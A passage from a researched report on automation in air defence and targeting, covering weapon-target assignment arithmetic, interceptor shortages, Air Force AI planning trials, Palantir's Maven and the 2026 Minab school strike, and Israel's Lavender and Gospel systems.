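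Neither fault spread through a fleet, but the June accident suggests that a stop control has to be within reach of the person in danger, because the towboat captain saw the problem at once and could do nothing about it.

### How strong is the military evidence?

There is very little direct evidence of military cascades. The F/A-18 shootdown is the closest well-documented case because several units reinforced one another's false belief, but only one aircraft was lost. No public investigation cited here describes an error that spread through a network and made many weapons attack their own side.

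There is slightly more evidence that identical systems can fail together. Scharre, relying on a retired Air Force general, describes eight F-22 fighters that crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. A fault that testing had not revealed shut down all their onboard computer systems, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Each aircraft had its own well-trained pilot, but this gave no protection against the fault. The incident did not involve a weapon.

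People have also stopped errors from spreading. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles after its satellites registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to higher headquarters. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction instead. Nobody knows what headquarters would have done if he had confirmed the warning.

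*AI and Autonomy in War*, from the research organisation CNA, judges the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths from commonly feared problems with military AI to be low, because armed forces use weapons within a larger process that includes other safeguards. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which one faulty machine acts alone, but it is weaker if the other safeguards depend on the same data, as the Patriot crew's check of a missing IFF reply did.

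CNA (2017) was more concerned about systems that don't work together properly. It found that such problems already raised the risk of friendly fire in American forces, and warned that they could be even more serious with autonomous systems. There is more public evidence for this concern than for a runaway cascade. In both the Tornado and the *Gettysburg* shootdowns, with a better connection, the crew that fired might have known the aircraft was friendly.

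## How does speed waste weapons or send them to the wrong place?

When several batteries share tracking data on the same attack, someone has to decide which battery fires at which object, and how many times. A large raid can require dozens of these decisions within a minute or two, so armed forces want software that proposes the whole plan. If the defence holds, a poor plan may go unnoticed until the next attack, when the launchers are empty or the loaded ones are in another country.

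### The weapon-target assignment problem

Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. The planner chooses how many weapons of each type to send at each target, so that the summed value of the surviving threats is on average as small as possible. In the notation of *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), the quantity to minimise is

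Σᵢ aᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Dⱼ for every weapon type j

Σ means "add up" and Π means "multiply together". The other symbols are:

- i is a target and j is a type of weapon.
- aᵢ is the value of target i. For an incoming missile, this is the damage it would do.
- pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type j destroys target i.
- xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type j that the plan sends at target i, always a whole number.
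- Dⱼ is the number of weapons of type j in stock.

The product is the chance that target i survives everything fired at it, provided the shots succeed or fail independently.

Suppose a battery has three identical interceptors, each with a 70 percent chance of destroying its target, and faces two missiles. One would do 10 units of damage and the other 2. The first interceptor should go to the more dangerous missile, where it prevents 7 units on average. The second should go there too, because it prevents another 2.1 units, compared with 1.4 for a first shot at the other missile. The third prevents more damage if fired at the less dangerous missile. When interceptors are identical, assigning each one where it prevents the most additional damage gives the best possible plan.

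This rule can fail badly when the weapons differ. For example, one interceptor and one gun might face a drone and a ballistic missile that would do equal damage. The interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping the drone and an 80 percent chance of stopping the missile, while the gun has an 80 percent chance against the drone and only 10 percent against the missile. The rule assigns the interceptor to the drone first because that is the most useful single shot, which leaves the gun to face the missile. On average, one of the two threats gets through. If the weapons swap targets, the average falls to 0.4.

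A computer can easily compare every plan for two weapons. But there are 10²⁰ ways to assign each of 20 different interceptors to one of ten targets, and a machine checking a billion plans a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Better methods skip most of those plans and solve many cases exactly. But *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) recounts that Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that assigning weapons to targets is an NP-complete problem. This means nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

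*Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) puts the usual time limit for air defence planning at a few seconds, so the software looks for a good plan rather than a perfect one.

The basic formula also doesn't account for later attacks. Each extra shot lowers the expected damage a little, so the formula's best plan fires every interceptor, even if the last few achieve almost nothing. Researchers correct for this by adding a penalty for each weapon used or by making it a second goal to use fewer weapons. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) also describes dynamic versions, in which the planner revises the pairings after each round. Someone still has to judge how valuable an interceptor will be in a later attack, because sensors can't measure that.

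### A good plan for the wrong targets

Suppose a battery has 12 interceptors and faces four real missiles and eight decoys. Assume each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. If the software labels everything as a missile, the best plan is to fire one interceptor at each object. Eight interceptors go to decoys, and an average of 1.2 real missiles get through (4 × 0.3). With correct labels, the battery would fire three interceptors at each real missile, and an average of 0.11 would get through (4 × 0.3³). Correct labels would reduce the chance that at least one missile gets through from 76 to 10 percent.

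In a third case the software recognises three of the missiles but takes the fourth for a decoy.

| How the software labels the objects | Best plan for those labels | Leakers the software predicts | Real leakers on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 as missiles | One shot at each | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| All 12 correctly | Three shots at each of four missiles | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Three missiles and nine decoys | Four shots at each of three missiles | 0.02 | 1.02 |

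The optimiser works perfectly in every row, but a single wrong label in the last row removes nearly all the benefit of recognising the decoys, because nobody fires at the fourth missile and it arrives. A commander who judged the plans by their predicted leakers would prefer that one. Faster software would produce the same plan sooner without correcting the label.

Defenses work better when the software reports its uncertainty. If it identified three missiles with certainty and reported that a fourth was somewhere among the other nine objects, the best plan would be to fire two shots at each identified missile and one at each of six of the other objects. On average, 0.80 missiles would get through, which is fewer than 1.02 but still far more than with correct labels.

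### Two shots at once, or one shot and a look

A crew that fires two interceptors at a missile at once, each with a 70 percent chance of destroying it, succeeds 91 percent of the time. The crew gets the same result by firing one, checking whether it hit, and firing the second only after a miss. This uses 1.3 interceptors on average instead of 2, which would save 70 interceptors over 100 missiles.

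This works only if there is time to look and the look is accurate. If one miss in ten looks like a kill and one kill in five looks like a miss, the overall chance of a kill falls to 89 percent and average use rises to 1.41 weapons per target.

The time available matters even more. In the ninety-second example from the first section, the crew that launched after 30 seconds had time for three separate shots, and the one that launched after 60 seconds had time for two. The next table shows what it takes to reach a 97.3 percent chance of a kill, assuming accurate looks.

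| Separate chances to launch | Firing pattern | Interceptors used on average |
|---|---|---|
| Three | One at a time, stopping after a kill | 1.39 |
| Two | One, then two more after a miss | 1.6 |
| One | Three at once | 3 |

Speed can save weapons as well as waste them. A crew that fires its first shot early has time to see the result before deciding whether to fire again. If it spends that time on checks, it has to fire a salvo instead.

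In the late summer of 2026, American forces fired about 82 interceptors at 20 Iranian ballistic missiles heading for an air base in Jordan, and stopped 18. UNN's *While Ukraine lacks sufficient air defense missiles* (2026), a Ukrainian report, attributes these numbers to the Wall Street Journal. If four interceptors had been fired at each missile, each with an independent 70 percent chance of stopping it, at least one missile would have gotten through in only about one raid in seven. The 70 percent is an assumption, and 20 missiles are too few to support a firm conclusion. But interceptors fired in one salvo can fail for the same reason, such as a tracking error, so the third and fourth may add less protection than this calculation predicts.

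Ukrainian crews often fire fewer interceptors than the rules call for. An air force officer quoted in UNIAN's *Украинцы сбивают баллистику одной ракетой Patriot* said they destroy ballistic missiles with one Patriot interceptor instead of the prescribed two to four. Skill may partly explain this, but scarcity would justify it even for an average crew. With ten interceptors against ten missiles and the same assumed 70 percent chance of a hit, firing one at each missile lets three through on average, while firing pairs at five of them lets 5.45 through. However, a crew that fires one at each has none left for a second try when it misses. Defense One (2026) reports that the shortage of Patriot interceptors is reducing Ukraine's ability to fight off ballistic missiles.

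### What the wars of 2025 and 2026 used up

The United States keeps its interceptor stocks secret, so public figures are mostly estimates. In the twelve-day war of June 2025, American forces reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s. THAAD is a ground-based system that hits ballistic missiles higher and farther away than Patriot can, and the SM-3 is a ship-launched missile with a similar purpose. CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* counted 534 THAAD interceptors delivered to American forces by then, so they fired more than a quarter of that total in twelve days. The next THAAD delivery to American forces was not due until April 2027.

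The 2026 war with Iran used far more Patriots. In the first 39 days, American forces fired between 1,060 and 1,430 of them, at $3.9 million each, according to CSIS figures reproduced by Small Wars Journal (2026). *Last Rounds?* describes CSIS's method, which starts with deliveries listed in budget documents, deducts 5 percent for training and tests, and subtracts reported or estimated use.

By late July, CSIS estimated that 759 to 827 Patriot and 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors remained (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Three people who knew the Pentagon's data told CNN that this was close to the internal figures (Winkie and Cohen, 2026, *US weapons stockpiles continue to dwindle with permanent end to Iran war*). About a week later, *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) gave a different account, citing two people who had seen the latest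 inventory report.

| | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war, CSIS estimate | about 2,200 | 452 |
| Left in late July, CSIS estimate | 759–827 | 234–278 |
| Left in early August, from the shares in Cohen and colleagues | about 1,100 | about 90 |

The last row applies the sources' shares of interceptors used (roughly half of the Patriots and nearly 80 percent of the THAADs) to the CSIS pre-war stock. The THAAD figures are hard to reconcile. Either American forces fired some 140 to 190 more THAAD interceptors in about a week, or the two counts cover different things. The Pentagon has confirmed neither count, and its chief spokesman said the military had everything it needed.

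Even by the lower estimates of use, the missiles will take years to replace. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that Patriot and THAAD stocks will need three years or more to return to pre-war levels. Lockheed Martin makes about 600 of the current model of Patriot interceptor a year, and about half go to other countries. AP's *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026) put American use of Patriots at about 1,500 and described the American stock in Europe as "beyond critical".

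To a commander in Europe or the Pacific, at least, that is misallocation on the largest scale. But the commanders in the Gulf were not necessarily wrong to fire. CSIS judged in April that the United States had enough missiles to finish the war with Iran and that the danger lay in a later war. On this view, Washington accepted that danger in order to win the war it was already fighting.

The radars that guide THAAD are even scarcer, and American forces have received only 13. Iran had destroyed one, so the United States probably had to bring in another before THAAD could help defend the Jordanian base, according to the report carried by UNN.

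### Software, doctrine or no cheaper weapon

An interceptor that stops a missile above a barracks is not wasted, whatever it cost. When a crew does waste weapons, one way to find the cause is to ask what change would have prevented it. If the crew would have held fire with a correct picture of the sky, the fault lies in the sensors or software. If they would have fired as many shots even with a correct picture, the cause is doctrine, the rules and habits that set how much to fire and what to defend. If they would have used a cheaper weapon had they owned one, officials made the mistake years earlier when they decided what to buy.

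The clearest case of wasted weapons comes from Israel. In March 2018, Iron Dome, a system built to shoot down short-range rockets, launched about ten interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reported that the army had set the system to a very high sensitivity and denied any human or technical error. At the article's price of $50,000 each, ten interceptors cost $500,000. The Times of Israel's *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* put the total at twice that.

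The army's defence is partly fair. The software followed its settings, which people had chosen because a missed rocket could kill someone. But they also had some warning that a sensitive system could launch interceptors at nothing. Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) describes an earlier launch after gunfire, when upgrades had made the system highly sensitive. That interceptor found no target and exploded in mid-air.

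Doctrine probably explains more of the interceptors that American forces fired at Iranian missiles. In June 2025, an American Patriot unit defended Al Udeid, a mostly evacuated air base in Qatar. A year later, according to NBC News reporting relayed by Winkie and Cohen, commanders were letting missiles fall if they were going to hit empty parts of a base. In terms of the assignment formula, they had lowered aᵢ for those missiles, which they could have done without changing the radar or software.

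The shortage of cheap weapons is clearest in defense against drones. CSIS found that American and Gulf forces had too few low-cost interceptors, so they also used aircraft guns and air-to-air missiles, some of the missiles costing $1 million each. CSIS considered this better than letting a drone through, but not a long-term solution. *The Days Of Army Air Defense Systems Firing Just One Type* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the US Army now wants a wider range of interceptors for its existing launchers.

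Ukrainian instructors in the Middle East claimed that American and Gulf crews fired up to eight Patriot missiles at a single drone, according to Republika's *Украинските инструктори на Блискиот Исток шокирани*, a Macedonian summary of a report in The Times. At more than $3 million each, eight missiles would cost over $24 million, while the drone was worth about $70,000. The instructors also said that the crews ran their systems in automatic mode, and thought this could use up the interceptors and cause friendly fire.

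If so, software would be partly to blame. But CSIS wrote that American forces rarely used Patriot against cheap drones, and that Gulf states may have done so in the first days. Both accounts could be true if the instructors mainly watched Gulf crews or remembered the worst examples. Without launch records, outsiders can't tell how many interceptors were fired at drones, or whether a person chose to fire them.

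### False alarms that move people and sensors

Besides wasting interceptors, the false alarm of March 2018 set off sirens that sent tens of thousands of Israelis to shelters, according to the British group BICOM. Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas positions in response, although nobody had fired a rocket. The Times of Israel notes that the army may have believed gunfire from a Hamas exercise was aimed at Israel. It also warns that such alarms can lead people to ignore later sirens.

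A false alarm can also leave other places undefended. Suppose a base sends its only ready pair of fighters to inspect every unknown object, and each trip takes 40 minutes. Three false alarms in a twelve-hour shift would keep the pair away for two hours, so an attack at a random moment in the shift would have a one-in-six chance of coming while the fighters were away. An enemy who can trigger the alarm could do so deliberately and attack once the fighters had left.

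Sensors have the same problem, because a radar can make only so many precise measurements a second. For example, a radar that could make 60 would measure each of four missiles 15 times a second, but only five times if eight decoys arrived with them. It would then collect two-thirds less information about each missile before anyone fired, making the missiles harder to tell from the decoys. At Tower 22, a single friendly drone occupied the crew and their best camera while the attacker approached.

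### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has run a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to test whether software can make such choices faster than people. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first trial, a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025.

The second trial, that summer, addressed the assignment problem almost directly. Six companies and one military team built tools to pick the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The developers watched crews work unaided, designed their tools around what they saw, and then compared crews with and without the tools. The official account is the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Major General Robert Claude,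 whose team led the trials, gave a less enthusiastic account in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

| | Official account | Claude's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time the software took | Under 10 seconds | About 8 seconds |
| Time people took | No figure | About 16 minutes |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as people produced | 10, against 3 from people |
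| Quality | On a par with people | Not all fully workable |

The speeds in the two accounts agree. The counts may differ because Claude described one problem, while the official figure covers a whole session. In that session, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Many plans could also be unworkable even if the results were "on a par with people", provided the people made many mistakes too.

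Claude's example of a bad plan was one that used an infrared-guided weapon under cloud, which could keep it from detecting its target. Such a plan wastes the weapon even when the target is right. He thought a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future. But if each check took 30 seconds, one person would need 50 hours to get through 6,000 options. Unless the software ranks the options well, most of the extra ones are of no use to a commander who needs one good plan.

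The third trial, in the autumn of 2025, set broader problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were workable. The organisers saw no hallucinations, which are invented details that the software presents as fact.

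The gap is large, but the comparison favoured the software. Henley compares the best of several tools with the people as a group. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, described other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up all the data and adjusted every spreadsheet beforehand.

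The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97 percent is therefore little evidence that the tools had overcome the weakness Claude described after the second trial. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing such plans was one of 13 steps towards an order that forces could carry out.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later trial in which a Space Force member led a mixed crew and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. This test was more realistic, but Henley gives no figures for speed or workable plans.

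### Assignment software that learns

Researchers are also trying to replace hand-written assignment methods with learned ones. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a large language model to assign interceptors to threats as the situation changes. Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in a simulation and gradually learns to favour those that score well. Once trained, such a program can produce a plan almost at once, which is attractive when there are only seconds to respond.

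The danger is that the real raid will differ from the simulated ones. A computing study that involved no weapons illustrates the problem. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) trained programs to decide how many copies of an online service to keep running as demand changed. One program, trained on randomly wandering demand, never violated its service target when demand was constant, periodic or steadily rising, but recorded 13.7 and 19.1 violations under two kinds of sudden surge.

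A second program handled surges better, with 8.1 violations in one of those tests, but it kept about a fifth more copies running. The air defence equivalent would be a planner that responds to surprises by firing more interceptors. A well-tuned fixed rule beat many of the learned programs under changed conditions because it had not adapted to any particular pattern of demand.

Missile attacks also come in surges, so the comparison with a server is worth taking seriously, though the server has little else in common with a Patriot battery. Fixed rules can fail too, as Patriot's fixed criteria for recognising missiles were wrong for the 2003 war. Before trusting either kind of planner, testers would need to run it against raids its designers had not prepared for, and count both the missiles stopped and the interceptors left.

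## What happens when AI speeds up the choice of targets?

In a bombing campaign the attacker chooses its own targets, whereas an air-defence crew must respond to whatever the enemy launches. Software now lets staff build the target list much faster. Many targets are fixed sites such as command posts and factories, so a mistake misallocates the missile and is more likely to kill civilians than friendly troops.

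### From raw data to a proposed strike

The main American tool for this work is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find possible militant hideouts in drone footage. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars.

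*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on the Maven system. Maven merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can then ask for a list of targets, such as missile batteries or communications nodes, ranked by strategic importance. For each target, the software identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes a direction of attack and a weapon. After the strike, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Commanders used to need eight or nine separate systems to do all this.

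Palantir added Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024. Claude scans and summarises documents, and according to Military Times it also drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who receives a finished draft may check its reasoning without asking whether the targeted building is really a base. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic because it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others to replace it.

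A September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that strikes have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (staff who match targets with weapons), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven is now used between the first intelligence and the later reviews. Commanders still decide what to strike, so a human remains in the loop, but the later reviewers depend heavily on information that Maven has already assembled.

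American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign.

News reports often credit Maven with "generating" targets, which can mean either finding new targets or working from an existing list. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, while people had compiled the list of fixed sites over decades. For a fixed site, "generating" a target therefore probably means selecting an existing entry, ranking it and pairing it with a weapon. Software that does this will pass on any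 mistake already in the entry unless someone has designed it to check for mistakes.

### How much time does each target get?

The opening day's rate in Iran, 1,000 targets in 24 hours or one every 86 seconds, measures the load on the whole staff, not the time anyone spent on a target. It can still show how many people a proper review would need:

people reviewing at any moment = time needed per target ÷ time between targets

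If a new target arrives every 86 seconds and a proper check takes an assumed 30 minutes, 21 people have to be reviewing at all times. Ten people could spend only about 14 minutes on each check without a queue building up.

Faster preparation makes the shortage worse. Suppose 20 staff members each need four hours to prepare a target. Together they produce five an hour, which two or three reviewers can check. If software cuts the preparation to five minutes, the same 20 people produce 240 targets an hour and would need 120 reviewers. These numbers are assumed too, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a similar change. They said that compiling and assessing a list of proposed targets took staff hours in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

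Preparation before the war spreads the work over a longer period. According to The New Indian Express, which credits Bloomberg, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. The next table assumes three twelve-hour days and 40 people who divide the work by speciality.

| Who reviews | Assumed number of people | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery specialists | 20 | 43 minutes |
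| Intelligence analysts | 15 | 32 minutes |
| Lawyers | 4 | 9 minutes |
| Commander | 1 | 2 minutes |

Everyone's time adds up to 86 minutes per target, but the commander has only two. In practice, he has to approve targets in batches and rely on the people below him, so his approval adds little protection against a mistake they have all missed.

Analysis from earlier years counts only if the site has stayed the same. Even if analysts spent a week studying a naval compound in 2012, their findings would not show that part of it later became a school.

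The load also varied during the war. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of one every four minutes. The first day was about three times as busy as the average because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the time at about 10:45. Bloomberg called the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

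Counts of the dead differ, and the best documented is in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The group identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and 95 to 111 injured. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the general prosecutor in Minab counted 156 dead. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July 2026) cites Iranian state media's figure of 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The prosecutor's list of pupils has 73 boys and 47 girls, though many articles describe the school as a girls' school.

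The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International, cited by Military Times, found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website.

An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the people choosing them. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

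The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the wall and the playground had appeared. The age of the images would then be only part of the explanation, because they might still have shown that something had changed. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would have had little reason for doubt unless they compared newer images with older ones.

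In the last days of February, planners sought strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on the list. The Minab site entered Maven under its old classification and was among the targets recommended for the first day. The New Indian Express, again crediting Bloomberg, reports that confidence in this classification remained high at every later stage. That confidence offers limited reassurance because reviewers who all rely on the same record add little independent evidence, like the Patriot batteries that repeated one another's reports of a missile in 2003.

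The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might have looked at the Minab site differently. They helped compile lists of schools and religious sites that forces must not strike, and suggested smaller weapons where civilians lived nearby, according to Michigan Public (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 percent, leaving fewer than 20 people across the department. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten people to one. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory.

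### Did anyone warn the commanders?

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. Combining data is a different task from checking how old it is, but someone who had heard that Maven combined more than 150 sources could easily have mistakenly assumed that it did both.

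CNN's sources described a more deliberate failure, in which senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's findings.

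The two accounts can both be true. Warnings may have reached senior commanders while more junior staff, seeing none in Maven, assumed that the data were sound. The warnings may also have covered too many targets to show which ones were dangerous. It is unclear from either account whether the Minab entry carried its own warning.

Rechecking the doubtful entries need not have taken long. If half of 1,000 targets had carried a warning and each took 30 minutes to recheck, 21 people could have finished in one twelve-hour shift. Finding 21 qualified people may have been harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said targeting had declined as a military career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely fill the jobs. He still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

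### An investigation without a published report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The formal investigation began in March, and its findings reached Central Command in April. In May the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

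No findings had appeared by late November. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg report, carried by The Straits Times, described plans to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. President Trump acknowledged in July that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, but he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

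Central Command also did without the intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. American forces normally assess a strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and what damage it did. In the third, analysts go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources said nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, and that failures going back years had caused the long delay.

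According to CNN's sources, investigators interviewed the people involved, but Central Command let only a handful of officers see the findings. That information might have helped commanders who were still attacking targets from the same database avoid a similar error.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and judged that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times notes that the report is not binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on it.

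### Software, database or commanders?

People have blamed the Minab strike on overreliance on AI, human failure to keep the records correct, and choices by the Pentagon's leaders. Bloomberg's sources mentioned all three when discussing the investigation, but outside commentators disagree sharply about which matters most.

Palantir rejects the first explanation. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate, according to Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk*, a newsletter and podcast critical of the company. But the software's users may not have understood that the contract leaves the government responsible for the data. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg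 that users' understanding of tools like Maven often differs from the contract terms.

Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blame humans. Analysts missed the changes in the satellite images, and either missed the public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. In the sources' view, more AI might have saved the children, because an internet search could have found the school and image-comparison software could have detected the new walls. Some targeting experts want an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, with a person investigating any mismatch.

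The best support for this argument is that after the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. The function has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. It is unclear how many real errors it misses or how often it raises a false alarm. It also can't rely too heavily on public maps, because an enemy could list a barracks as a school.

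Albergotti's claim that AI would be unlikely to make this error is too strong. Software might well avoid it by comparing old and new images, but will repeat it if given only the old database entry. The new function also makes it harder to clear the technology of all blame, because if Palantir could add such a check within months of the strike, someone could have asked for one before the war.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) holds the institution primarily responsible. Crootof notes that American forces had made similar mistakes long before, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. After 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce such errors, but Hegseth's department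 then eliminated their positions. Crootof argues that the cuts also hurt the military, because each mistaken strike uses resources that commanders need for real targets.

One difficulty with her argument is that the civilian-harm programme's staff did not find the wrong entry for Minab either, even in the years when the programme was growing. They may never have had a reason to look at that town. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a review by the team before the strike would have raised questions about the site.

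The disaster would not have happened without the database error. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. The entry had been wrong for years, but it led to deaths only when commanders ordered a huge opening attack and approved old targets without fresh checks. If CNN's sources are right, they did so despite warnings.

Maven's contribution is harder to judge. It helped put the site on the list for the first day, though officers could easily have chosen a known naval compound without it. It also made it practical to prepare so many targets so quickly, which left less time to question each one. The unpublished interviews may show whether anyone skipped a check because they trusted the software. For now, there is stronger evidence that the database and the commanders were at fault than that Maven was.

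### Lavender and Gospel

In Gaza, Israeli software reportedly played a more direct part in proposing targets. *The Fog of AI War* (Csernatoni, 2026) describes two systems, Lavender and Gospel. Lavender used surveillance data to score tens of thousands of Palestinian men, and the military reportedly used the scores to identify suspected militants. Analysts spent an average of 20 seconds on each recommendation, mostly to confirm that the target was male. Gospel recommended buildings and other infrastructure as targets. It produced 200 recommendations in under two weeks, when officers might previously have produced 50 in a year.

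The journalist Yuval Abraham published the Lavender figures in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that a sample check had found it wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

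Outsiders can't settle this dispute without records of the reviews. If the officers are right that each check took 20 seconds, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or a little over 17 twelve-hour shifts.

Checking a target's sex would also miss most of the errors. Assume ten of every 100 people on the list are there by mistake, and nine of those ten are men. The check removes one woman and leaves nine wrongly marked men among the remaining 99, so the error rate falls only from 10 to 9.1 percent. Spending a full minute on this check would catch no more errors. To catch the rest, a reviewer would have to examine why the system marked each man, which takes longer and requires access to the evidence.

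Gospel's reported output is more than 100 times the earlier rate. Unless the military also hired 100 times as many reviewers or made each review much faster, most recommendations could not have received as much attention as officers gave to their earlier 50 a year. Recommendations don't always lead to strikes, though, and commanders may have rejected many of them.

Lavender's reported errors came from software that judged people by patterns in data, while the error at Minab came from an old human-made record that was wrong about a building. A better database would have saved the school but might have done little for a man whose movements happened to resemble a militant's. In both cases, the reported checks did not establish whether the target was military. Reviewers in Gaza confirmed that a person was male but not that he was a militant, and those in the American campaign accepted that the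 site was a base without finding out whether it still was one.

### More strikes and more mistakes

Faster targeting can kill more civilians even if each strike is as accurate as before. Suppose one strike in 1,000 hits a site that has become civilian. A staff that attacks 50 targets a year would make this mistake about once in 20 years. At the same rate, the 13,000 strikes in Iran would include about 13 such mistakes in 38 days. To keep the number of mistakes from rising, the error rate would have to fall as fast as the number of strikes grows.

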